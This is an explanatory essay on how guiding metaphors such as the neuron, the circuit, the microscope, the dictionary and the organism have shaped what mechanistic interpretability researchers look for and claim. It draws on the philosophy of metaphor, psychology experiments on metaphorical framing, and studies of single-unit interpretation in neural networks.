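# How guiding metaphors have steered what interpretability researchers look for and claim

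## What do interpretability researchers study, and which comparisons do they use?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, the kind of system behind image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on, and nobody chooses those numbers one by one. Mechanistic interpretability, a prominent branch of the field, explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Chris Olah, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, coined the name and first used it in public in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Olah wanted to separate the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's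 answer but do not explain the computation in between. The label has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses of it, the broadest of which covers all research on interpreting AI models.

Interpretability researchers use comparisons to describe their work. They call a network's units neurons and groups of connected parts circuits. They also compare the network's learned concepts to entries in a dictionary, the network itself to an organism, and their own tools to microscopes. It is easier to judge how these comparisons affected the research after seeing what researchers study described literally.

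### A network small enough to work by hand

A simple example is a network that takes two numbers, the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture. It has a layer of two units that each receive both numbers. The first unit multiplies the left brightness by 1 and the right brightness by −1, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The second unit does the same with the signs swapped. These multipliers are the weights. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b is a constant, here zero.

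For a picture with brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. These values are called activations, and researchers use the same word for the whole layer's list, (2, 0). A last unit adds the two activations and outputs 2. Flipping the picture changes the list to (0, 2), but the last unit still outputs 2, so the network measures the contrast between the halves regardless of which is brighter. A person can easily pick these weights by hand, but in a real network a training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples, and a layer may have thousands of units.

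The list (2, 0) can also be plotted as a point on a graph, with one axis for each unit. A direction on that graph is a weighted combination of units. The direction (1, 0) is the first unit alone, and it tracks "the left half is brighter". The last unit weights the two units equally, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1) and tracks "the halves differ". Neither unit tracks that property alone, so somebody who inspected the units one at a time would miss it.

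Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads as well as ordinary units. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and brings over a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. Then a block of ordinary units, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's list separately. Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the list, so the list at any layer equals the starting list plus everything that earlier parts have added, and researchers can examine each contribution separately.

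Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use a sentence about a Mr Dursley to illustrate how attention heads combine. The model splits his name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reaches "Mr D", the model should continue with "urs". One head has recorded, at the position of "urs", that "D" came just before. A second head, at the new "D", finds that record and raises the probability of "urs". Researchers call this second head an induction head.

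### What they look for inside

A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, usually as a direction in a layer's activations. In the toy network, "the halves differ" is a feature. Researchers have never quite settled on a definition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour, and it allows shapes other than straight directions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) concedes that its notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

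A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper explains this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

In a layer of two units whose values can be negative, three features fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a later unit aligned with its direction receives 1. A unit aligned with either of the other two directions receives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When two features are present together, the unit for each receives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together, though at least one unit takes part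 in representing all three. A layer of n units has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, since they can also form in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

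A circuit is a subgraph of a network that researchers say carries out a task. It consists of features or components and the connections between them. The term's meaning has changed since *Zoom In*, where the nodes of a circuit were features. Rai and colleagues note that later researchers applied the word to connections between whole components of a transformer. In this later sense, the two heads that complete Mr Dursley's name are also a circuit.

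Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see how the output changes. Setting the first unit of the toy network to zero lowers the output for the picture (3, 1) from 2 to 0 and leaves the output for (1, 3) unchanged. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or an extracted circuit matches what the full model does. A circuit with only the first unit matches the toy network on every picture with a brighter left half but fails on every picture with a brighter right half. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to measure it.

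### Five comparisons, with dates

A framing is a comparison that gives a research group its vocabulary, the objects it expects to find and its standards of evidence. The five framings that matter most here appeared over some eighty years.

- 1943, the neuron. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, were writing about real nerve cells. They idealised the cell as an all-or-none switch that fires when enough of its synapses are active, so that symbolic logic could describe nets of such cells. Engineers later kept the unit and its name and gave it adjustable weights.
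- November 2019, the microscope. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, presents Olah's idea of "microscope AI". People would train a network on data about the world and then look inside it to learn what it had picked up. In this version the network is the instrument and the world is the specimen.
- March 2020, the circuit, and with it the first sustained use of biology. *Zoom In* proposed circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning". It also turned the microscope round, so that the network became the specimen.
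- April 2020, the microscope as a product. OpenAI's *Microscope* was a public collection of pictures showing what excites each neuron in a handful of vision networks, which the company called "model organisms".
- September and October 2023, the dictionary. Dictionary learning is an established mathematical technique: given many signals, find a list of elements such that each signal is roughly a sum of a few of them. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), equated it with the search for features in superposition, and they credit Yun and colleagues with applying it to a language model in 2021. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, brought it to prominence a month later.
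- March 2025, biology as the headline. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, put the word in their title and compared their task with that of biologists facing the products of evolution.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and its items are candidate features. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's short summary of its 2023 work, reports that the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

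The neuron comparison also changed direction. McCulloch and Pitts used the formal unit as a simplified picture of the brain. They showed that an imaginary net with fixed connections could stand in for a net that learns, but added that neither of them considered this formal equivalence "a factual explanation". By the 2020s, researchers were using ideas from brain research to describe the study of artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that leading figures in mechanistic interpretability have called their field the neuroscience of artificial neural networks.

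Besides these five comparisons, researchers also compare neural networks to computer programs. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to a 2021 report by Elhage and colleagues, who likened it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Hubinger reports that Olah expected the recovered code to be enormous, perhaps the size of the Linux kernel, yet faithful to the model and understandable. The program comparison resembles the circuit comparison, since both treat the network as a device with a readable design. It fits less well with the comparison to biology. According to the essay *Interpretability through two lenses*, the claim that language models are "grown" and not engineered has become a trope among people who study their inner workings. Lindsey and colleagues use both comparisons within a few lines, stating their goal as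 reverse engineering and then turning to living organisms.

### *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* combines several of these framings. Six researchers at OpenAI (Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter) published it on 10 March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal that Olah had founded. The paper opened a series of articles on InceptionV1 and argued for a new kind of research, in which people would spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections. Olah wrote most of the text. Cammarata helped develop the framing and brought in the link to systems biology, from which the group took the idea of a motif, a pattern that recurs across many circuits. The group borrowed ideas through conversations as well as books. They had presented their work at a neuroscience centre, and they thank neuroscientists for criticism of their methods.

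The essay claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks, which it calls universality. It models these claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and it calls its own claims speculative. Its only evidence for universality is anecdotal and comes from a few simple visual features found in several networks.

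Olah and colleagues presented their claims both as empirical claims about the nature of networks and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". The first claim is empirically wrong if networks hold important information in forms that no set of directions captures, but it could still be good advice if researchers learn more by looking for directions. This makes it harder to say what would count against the programme, because a defender who loses the empirical point can still defend the claim as advice. Olah and colleagues guarded against this to some extent by writing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, since that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

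Olah and colleagues drew their standards of evidence from the same comparisons as their vocabulary. They thought the field had not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed a third approach, based on natural science, that treats the network as something to investigate, "perhaps similar to an organism in biology". To readers who worried that pictures of neurons were too qualitative to be science, they replied that the discovery of cells under the microscope was also a qualitative result.

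### Live comparisons and settled terms

Some borrowed words no longer work as comparisons. When Anthropic's researchers count 512 neurons in a layer, they mean 512 computed numbers, and replacing "neurons" with "units" would not change the meaning. InfoQ (2020), writing for software developers about OpenAI's Microscope, still explained that units "are analogous to neurons", though specialists had long since stopped needing the reminder. "Dictionary" was an established mathematical term before interpretability researchers adopted it.

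A comparison is live when people draw conclusions from it. A rough test is to replace the metaphorical term with its definition and see whether the argument still holds. "This circuit computes the answer" still holds when "circuit" is replaced with "subgraph." OpenAI's argument for concentrating on a few vision networks holds up less well, because the company justified the choice by pointing out that biologists concentrate on a few model organisms. That comparison is live, since the choice would need another reason without it.

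An established term can begin to guide research as a metaphor again. "Neuron" had been routine vocabulary for decades when Olah and colleagues borrowed tests from visual neuroscience to argue that certain units detect curves. The resemblance to nerve cells again influenced their research, if only by suggesting which experiments to run. An analogy can also shape how researchers present a hypothesis even when they caution against it. Lindsey and colleagues warn in a note that the analogy between features and cells "shouldn't be taken too literally", but they still use it to introduce their hypothesis that features are the basic units of computation.

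These metaphors may have changed what researchers looked for and what they claimed to have found, or they may only have given names to work that would have gone ahead anyway. Saphra and Wiegreffe give some reason to suspect the second. They describe an older community of language researchers who were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. Those researchers had their own vocabulary of probes, attention maps and representational similarity, but they too tied concepts to single neurons and behaviour to particular components. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the older community had already found much of what the newer one found.

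## How can a metaphor steer research, and what would show that it had?

A borrowed word can steer research only if it brings expectations with it. If researchers start calling a subgraph a circuit but treat it exactly as before, only the name has changed. Philosophers and psychologists have several accounts of how a comparison can do more than supply a name.

### What a comparison brings with it

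The philosopher Max Black used the example "man is a wolf". The metaphor reminds readers of common beliefs about wolves (that they are fierce, hungry and always fighting), and readers then view people through those beliefs, noticing cruelty more and kindness less. Black wrote in *More about metaphor* that the maker of a metaphor "selects, emphasizes, suppresses, and organizes" features of the subject. The metaphor relies on the common beliefs about wolves, whether or not they are true. Engineers who borrow from biology may likewise be borrowing a textbook simplification of it.

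Black called this the interaction view because he thought the influence ran both ways, so that calling people wolves also makes wolves seem more human. The neuron comparison has also run both ways, since it changed direction after 1943.

Black's account leaves it unclear which beliefs will carry over. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people transfer relations between things and drop the attributes of single things. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they conclude that the nucleus attracts the electrons and that the electrons revolve around it, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. People also prefer relations that belong to one causal system, a preference Gentner called systematicity. They don't transfer the relation "hotter than" between the sun and the planets, because it doesn't help explain the orbits.

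Gentner's rule suggests that a comparison would push research toward relations found in the more familiar of the two systems. Once people have lined up the systems, they can notice that one of these relations has not yet been found in the unfamiliar system, which gives them a reason to look for it. They have much less reason to look for something that has no counterpart in the familiar system.

### Hesse's three kinds of analogy, worked through for cells

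Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, was more concerned with when such expectations are justified. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) she divided a comparison into three parts: the positive analogy (known similarities), the negative analogy (known differences), and the neutral analogy (properties that scientists don't yet know to be shared or not). Physicists who compared gas molecules to billiard balls knew that both move and collide, and that molecules have no painted colours. The neutral analogy was the useful part, because it contained everything else they knew about colliding balls, which might or might not hold for gases. Hesse wrote that a model can suggest extensions of a theory because scientists know more about the model than about the theory's subject (quoted in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*).

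*Zoom In* modelled its claims about features on Schwann's claims about cells. The analogy "features are like cells", as it stood when the essay appeared in 2020, can be sorted by Hesse's scheme roughly as follows.

| Cells | Features | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Some have a job that an observer can identify. | Some track a property that an observer can identify. | Positive |
| They act on one another, and damage to some of them changes what the body does. | They feed into later features, and altering some of them changes the output. | Positive |
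| A membrane separates each cell from its neighbours. | A direction has no boundary and can share its units with other directions. | Negative |
| Every cell comes from an earlier cell. | Training adjusts the weights, and features do not reproduce. | Negative |
| Cells and what they secrete make up the whole body. | Features may or may not account for everything the network computes. | Neutral |
| Two people who count the cells in a slice of tissue should agree. | Two good methods may or may not find the same features. | Neutral |
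| The same types recur in different individuals. | The same features may or may not recur in different networks. | Neutral |

The comparison with cells is good in that each of the neutral rows raises a question that an experiment can answer. Researchers can delete everything in a layer except the features they have found and see how well the network still works. They can also run two methods on one network, or one method on two networks, and compare the lists of features.

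Hesse also held that a likeness between two cases supports a further likeness only if the causes at work in the familiar case are not among the known differences. Bodies consist of cells throughout because they grow by cell division from a single cell, but features do not divide. So the fact that cells make up the whole body gives very little reason to expect that features make up the whole computation. There may be other good reasons to expect this, but they would have to come from facts about networks.

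### Promissory notes and wishful names

Some philosophers, such as Mario Bunge, have thought that a mature theory can drop its analogies, as electrodynamics dropped its elastic tubes of force. Richard Boyd disagreed, at least about young sciences. In *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979), he separated metaphors that only help to teach a theory, such as the atom as a miniature solar system, from "theory-constitutive" metaphors, which are part of the theory itself because scientists do not yet have a literal way to say the same thing. Boyd thought the vagueness of these metaphors was useful because it lets scientists refer to something before they can define it and prompts them to find out how far the likeness goes.

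Boyd's view is that a theory-constitutive metaphor has no adequate definition, which complicates the rough test of swapping a metaphorical term for its definition. "Feature" may be such a metaphor, since its meaning is unsettled.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is the readable name a programmer gives to a piece of a program, and it doesn't affect how the program runs. AI researchers were calling their procedures UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and McDermott argued that this assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. His best example was the General Problem Solver, a famous early program that solved puzzles. By 1976 people used only its initials, which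 misled nobody, but he thought the full name had caused years of needless excitement.

The toy network that measures left-right contrast shows how easily this happens. Someone who tested it on pictures with one side dark and the other bright might call it an edge detector. But a picture with a bright top and a dark bottom has a sharp edge, and the output is zero because the left and right halves are equally bright. A smooth fade from left to right has no edge and gives a large output. The label "edge detector" fits the pictures that the person happened to try, but the network computes the difference between left and right.

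The warning remains relevant despite better engineering. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that experts still describe AI systems in words that assume the systems have understanding or agency, which is disputed.

Boyd and McDermott would probably disagree about the term "feature". Boyd considers a fuzzy central term normal in a young science, while McDermott would want to know what evidence justifies it. Much depends on whether the researchers who use the term have said what result would make them withdraw it. If they have, the term is provisional and later work can justify it, but if no result could count against it, McDermott's complaint applies.

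Steering is also hard to measure because vocabulary and techniques usually change together. The AI researcher Philip Agre, quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), observed that people who pair a new method with a new way of talking can hardly apply it to real cases without inventing further methods. If they use existing methods instead, these may pull the new one back towards the old mechanisms and the old way of talking.

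### Do metaphors change how people reason?

Psychologists have tested the effect directly, mostly on political questions. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. In the first experiment, with 485 students, 74% of the answers from the beast group favoured police and punishment over social reform, compared with 56% from the virus group. In a second experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus". Among the 253 people analysed, who were recruited online, the figures were 71% and 54%.

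Three further experiments looked at how this happened:

- People who gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor showed no difference (64% and 65%, among 236 people). The word on its own did nothing.
- When people chose which of four issues to investigate further, 40% of the beast group picked policing or prisons, against 22% of the virus group. There were 178 people in this experiment.
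- When the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, the difference in what people chose to investigate disappeared.

The experiment on what to investigate is the closest of the five to scientific research, but it was small, and its result only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same two psychologists, reported an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

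Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then failed to find the effect in four experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and versions without the report's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Participants ranked five policies. The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the next two had 259 and 252 Americans. These samples were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 participants. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), its averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, reading the report increased support for enforcement, whichever version people read.

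Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the problem was one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, but by 2014 Americans rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled part of the fourth experiment with a new one, for 876 people in all. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34% of the beast group and 30% of the virus group chose enforcement. With it counted as enforcement, the figures are 54% and 61%, an effect in the wrong direction. A result that changes direction with the coding of one answer is weak evidence, even though they had a survey to justify the new coding. Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy. Among 521 people who chose between more street patrols and better education, 61% of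 the beast group and 53% of the virus group chose patrols.

They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral word, since people rate a crime "problem" as less severe than a crime "beast" or "virus". This is a fair point about how to interpret the control group, but it doesn't explain why the beast and virus groups in Steen's data gave such similar answers on the original measure.

In meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, the average effect is small but above zero. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found a correlation of 0.07 between the use of a metaphor and a change in attitude, or about half a percent of the variation between people. The correlation rose to 0.42 under the best conditions, when a single new metaphor for a familiar subject came early in the message. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through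 words vs. concepts*, pooled 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no group that read a plain version. They found a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, of 0.11. An effect of that size would put the average person who read a metaphor at about the 54th percentile of those who did not.

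Brugman and colleagues also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. News coverage can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls, without using any racing terms. The average effect was d = 0.04 for metaphorical words and d = 0.22 for metaphorical concepts. Some of that gap may not be due to metaphor, because a story about polls contains different information from a story about policies. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer positive results, so the true averages may be lower.

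The participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on a subject outside their work, so the results do not measure how metaphors affect scientists. The effect on researchers could be much larger, because they may use one metaphor for years, train students in it and build software around it, or smaller, because they know the subject and get results that can contradict the metaphor. The experiments still make it unsafe to assume that a vivid word changed anyone's mind. They also give some reason to distrust researchers' reports about their own influences, whether they say a metaphor affected them or say it didn't.

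### Why shared words prove little

A set of papers that use the word "circuit" and look for circuits isn't enough to show that the word guided the research. The researchers could have found the subgraphs first and then picked a convenient name. They could also have learned the word from colleagues along with a piece of software, and the software could have determined what they looked for. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that scientists' tools tend to turn into their theories, in which case one tool could produce both the metaphor and the experiments. Some of the words may also be just labels by now, as "GPS" (originally "General Problem Solver") was by 1976.

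The absence of a metaphor's words also proves little, because people can work within a comparison without using its vocabulary, as the election example shows. A researcher who writes "component" throughout may still expect each component to have one job, as the parts of a radio do.

### Four tests

Better evidence has to come from what researchers did and the order in which they did it. The theories and experiments above suggest four things to look for in the history of each framing.

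1. Timing: the framing came before the search. In the Addison experiments a metaphor at the end of the report had no effect on what people chose to investigate, and a comparison that researchers add while writing up their results cannot have guided the work behind those results.
2. Choice: the framing changed which experiments people ran. The best evidence is an experiment that would have had little point without the comparison, or a decision that the researchers themselves justified by it, such as OpenAI's choice of "model organisms".
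3. Overclaim: researchers asserted untested implications of the framing as findings. In Hesse's terms, they moved an item from the neutral analogy to the positive one without an experiment. McDermott's programmers did this whenever they named a procedure after the ability they hoped it had.
4. Comparison: people with another framing looked for something else. This is the nearest that history comes to giving one group the beast and another the virus.

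Publication dates are a crude guide to whether a metaphor came before the findings. *Zoom In* presented its comparison with cells and its findings about InceptionV1 together, so its publication date does not show which came first. Earlier talks, drafts and acknowledgements are more useful where they survive.

Overclaiming shows that a framing affected what researchers wrote, but it doesn't show that the framing affected what they looked for. A team could run the same experiments it would have run anyway and then overstate the results. A framing can also lead careful researchers to run a narrow set of experiments and report them accurately. The only sign of its influence would then be an experiment that nobody ran. Such gaps are hard to see from inside one research group, which is why the comparison with outsiders matters.

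That comparison has its own weakness, because researchers choose their framings, whereas psychologists assigned the beast and virus metaphors at random. Researchers who prefer biological metaphors to engineering ones may also differ in their training, equipment and employers, so a difference between the two groups' work suggests, but does not show, that the metaphor influenced it. Finding no difference can be more informative. If groups with unrelated vocabularies studied similar networks and ran much the same experiments at about the same time, their metaphors probably did not determine what they looked for, however often those metaphors appear in their papers.

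## What did calling the units "neurons" make researchers look for?

By the time anyone wanted to look inside an artificial network, physiologists had spent decades recording from single nerve cells to find out what made each one fire. Comparing units to neurons led interpretability researchers to ask the same question about their units and borrow several of the tests. Many also adopted the expectation that a good unit would respond to one thing that people could name.

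### From nerve cells to grandmother cells

The neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 was a switch in a logical net and didn't stand for anything in particular. The idea that a single cell could stand for something specific came from experiments on animals. For *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (1959) put fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and projected spots and slits of light onto a screen. Many cells fired for a slit at one angle but hardly at all for a slit at 90 degrees to it. Physiologists call a plot of a cell's firing against the slit's angle a tuning curve.

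Horace Barlow built a theory on such findings in *Single units and sensation* (1972), which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for psychology. Barlow held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the things people have words for. He also held that faster firing means greater certainty that the pattern is present. Anyone who accepts both ideas can study a cell by finding and naming whatever makes it fire hardest.

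The extreme version is the "grandmother cell", a single cell that stands for one person. Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, invented it for a class in about 1969, in a story about a surgeon who destroys every cell that responds to a patient's mother and then looks for the grandmother cells. Neuroscientists mostly used the phrase to mock the idea. Barlow's view was less extreme, since he expected any scene to activate a number of cells at once.

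The joke became less absurd in 2005, when Quian Quiroga and colleagues published *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and found one cell that fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for almost nothing else in the set. But the set had only about a hundred pictures, and in a later session the same cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

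### The search for meaningful units

The "cat neuron" of 2012 is the clearest case of the comparison guiding an experiment. In *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled stills from YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether units for particular kinds of object would form without labels, and they wrote that the grandmother-neuron conjecture had inspired the approach. They then searched the network for the units that best separated faces and cats from other pictures. The best face unit was right about 82% of the time. The best cat unit was a fairly weak detector, right about 75% of the time when always answering "no" would have scored about 65%.

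Researchers found the "sentiment neuron" differently, through a statistical method that required no belief in grandmother cells. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few of them as possible, and noticed that it relied heavily on one. That unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for all 4,096. Fixing its value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

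Bau, Zhou and colleagues made the search systematic in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled 63,305 pictures in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appeared, from colours and textures to lamps and dogs. For each unit, they compared the regions where it was most active with the regions marked for every concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered, and a unit counted as a detector if it scored above 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach that score when only about 8% of each overlaps the other, so a unit could be called a "lamp detector" even if most of the area where it was most active lay outside the lamps.

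*Network Dissection* also reported a better argument for studying single units. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of one layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of many units. The layer still held exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. The original units were therefore special in some way, probably because the cut-off at zero applies to each unit separately, which would be true whatever the units were called. But the design and the name both go back to nerve cells with a firing threshold, so it is hard to say how much the word "neuron" led researchers to search single units.

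Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) continued the comparison with the brain in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They described a unit that fires for photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider", and likened such units to the cells that Quian Quiroga's group had found.

### Seven arguments for a curve detector

The most careful work in this tradition concerned units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units do detect curves.

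1. Feature visualisation. An algorithm adjusts a picture to make the unit fire as strongly as possible, and the result is reliably a curve. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, which shows that curves cause firing. Other things might cause it too.
2. Dataset examples. The photographs that excite the unit most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain poorer curves or slightly wrong angles. This tests the unit on ordinary pictures and could expose a second kind of trigger.
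3. Synthetic examples. The researchers drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The unit fired only near its own angle and gave no strong response to straight lines or sharp corners, which rules out the most obvious rival descriptions.
4. Joint tuning. As the researchers rotated a picture, one curve detector gradually stopped firing and the next began. The units form a family that covers all 360 degrees, with each member detecting a rotated version of the same shape.
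5. Implementation. The weights show how the unit works. At every point along the curve, earlier detectors with a similar orientation excite it and those with an opposing orientation inhibit it. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.
6. Use. The later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, so the network uses the output as information about curves.
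7. Reconstruction. The researchers set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. Their account was therefore complete enough to build from.

Olah and colleagues credited visual neuroscience with dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves, and thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and families of neurons. These acknowledgments are good evidence that the comparison changed which experiments people ran, and here it improved the work. Reading the weights and rebuilding the unit owe less to neuroscience, because they depend on seeing and editing every connection, which researchers can do in a network but not in a brain.

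Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the seven arguments do not rule out that something else occasionally makes the unit fire. All seven also start with a unit that somebody has already chosen, so they would not reveal a property that only a combination of units tracks, such as "the halves differ" in the toy network.

### Evidence against the single unit

Soon after the cat neuron was reported, researchers began to question whether single units were special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) collected the pictures that most activated a unit, then did the same for a random mixture of units from the same layer. Both sets seemed to have a theme, such as round white flowers or a certain kind of dog, and the researchers found no difference in how meaningful the units and mixtures were. However, they judged by eye, and *Network Dissection* did find a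 difference using labelled pictures. The clearest finding of the 2013 paper is that a theme among a few top pictures is poor evidence that a unit is special.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the selective units mattered, using a selectivity index from neuroscience. The index is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, minus its average on the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then ablated units in image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. Highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones, so researchers who studied only the nameable units were choosing them because they were easy to describe. Zhou and colleagues replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual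 Units in CNNs via Ablation*, that removing one unit could sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

The best-known evidence against interpreting networks one unit at a time came from the same essay as the curve detectors. InceptionV1 unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether it was detecting something the two have in common, and concluded from feature visualisation that it was "not some subtle shared feature". Such units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

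They also traced a car detector whose output spread, in the next layer, into several units that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had a clean car unit before mixing it with other things, they concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, a way to save neurons. This was the original example of superposition.

The problem looked worse in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT, using four datasets. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious pattern, but in another they shared a different one. A researcher with only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong or, at best, partly right. The same thing happened with random directions in BERT's activation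 space.

OpenAI then tried to explain large numbers of neurons. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and write a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a little over 1,000 (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

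*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) criticised a stronger claim, that particular neurons store particular facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) had reported finding a handful of neurons in BERT for a given fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. Niu and colleagues used the same kind of method to find neurons for grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. They also tested edits more strictly. A model that has learned a new capital for a country should also name that country when asked which country the city is the capital of, but edited models often did not. "Knowledge neuron" was a wishful name in McDermott's sense, because changing the probability of a word in one sentence is much less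 than changing what a model knows.

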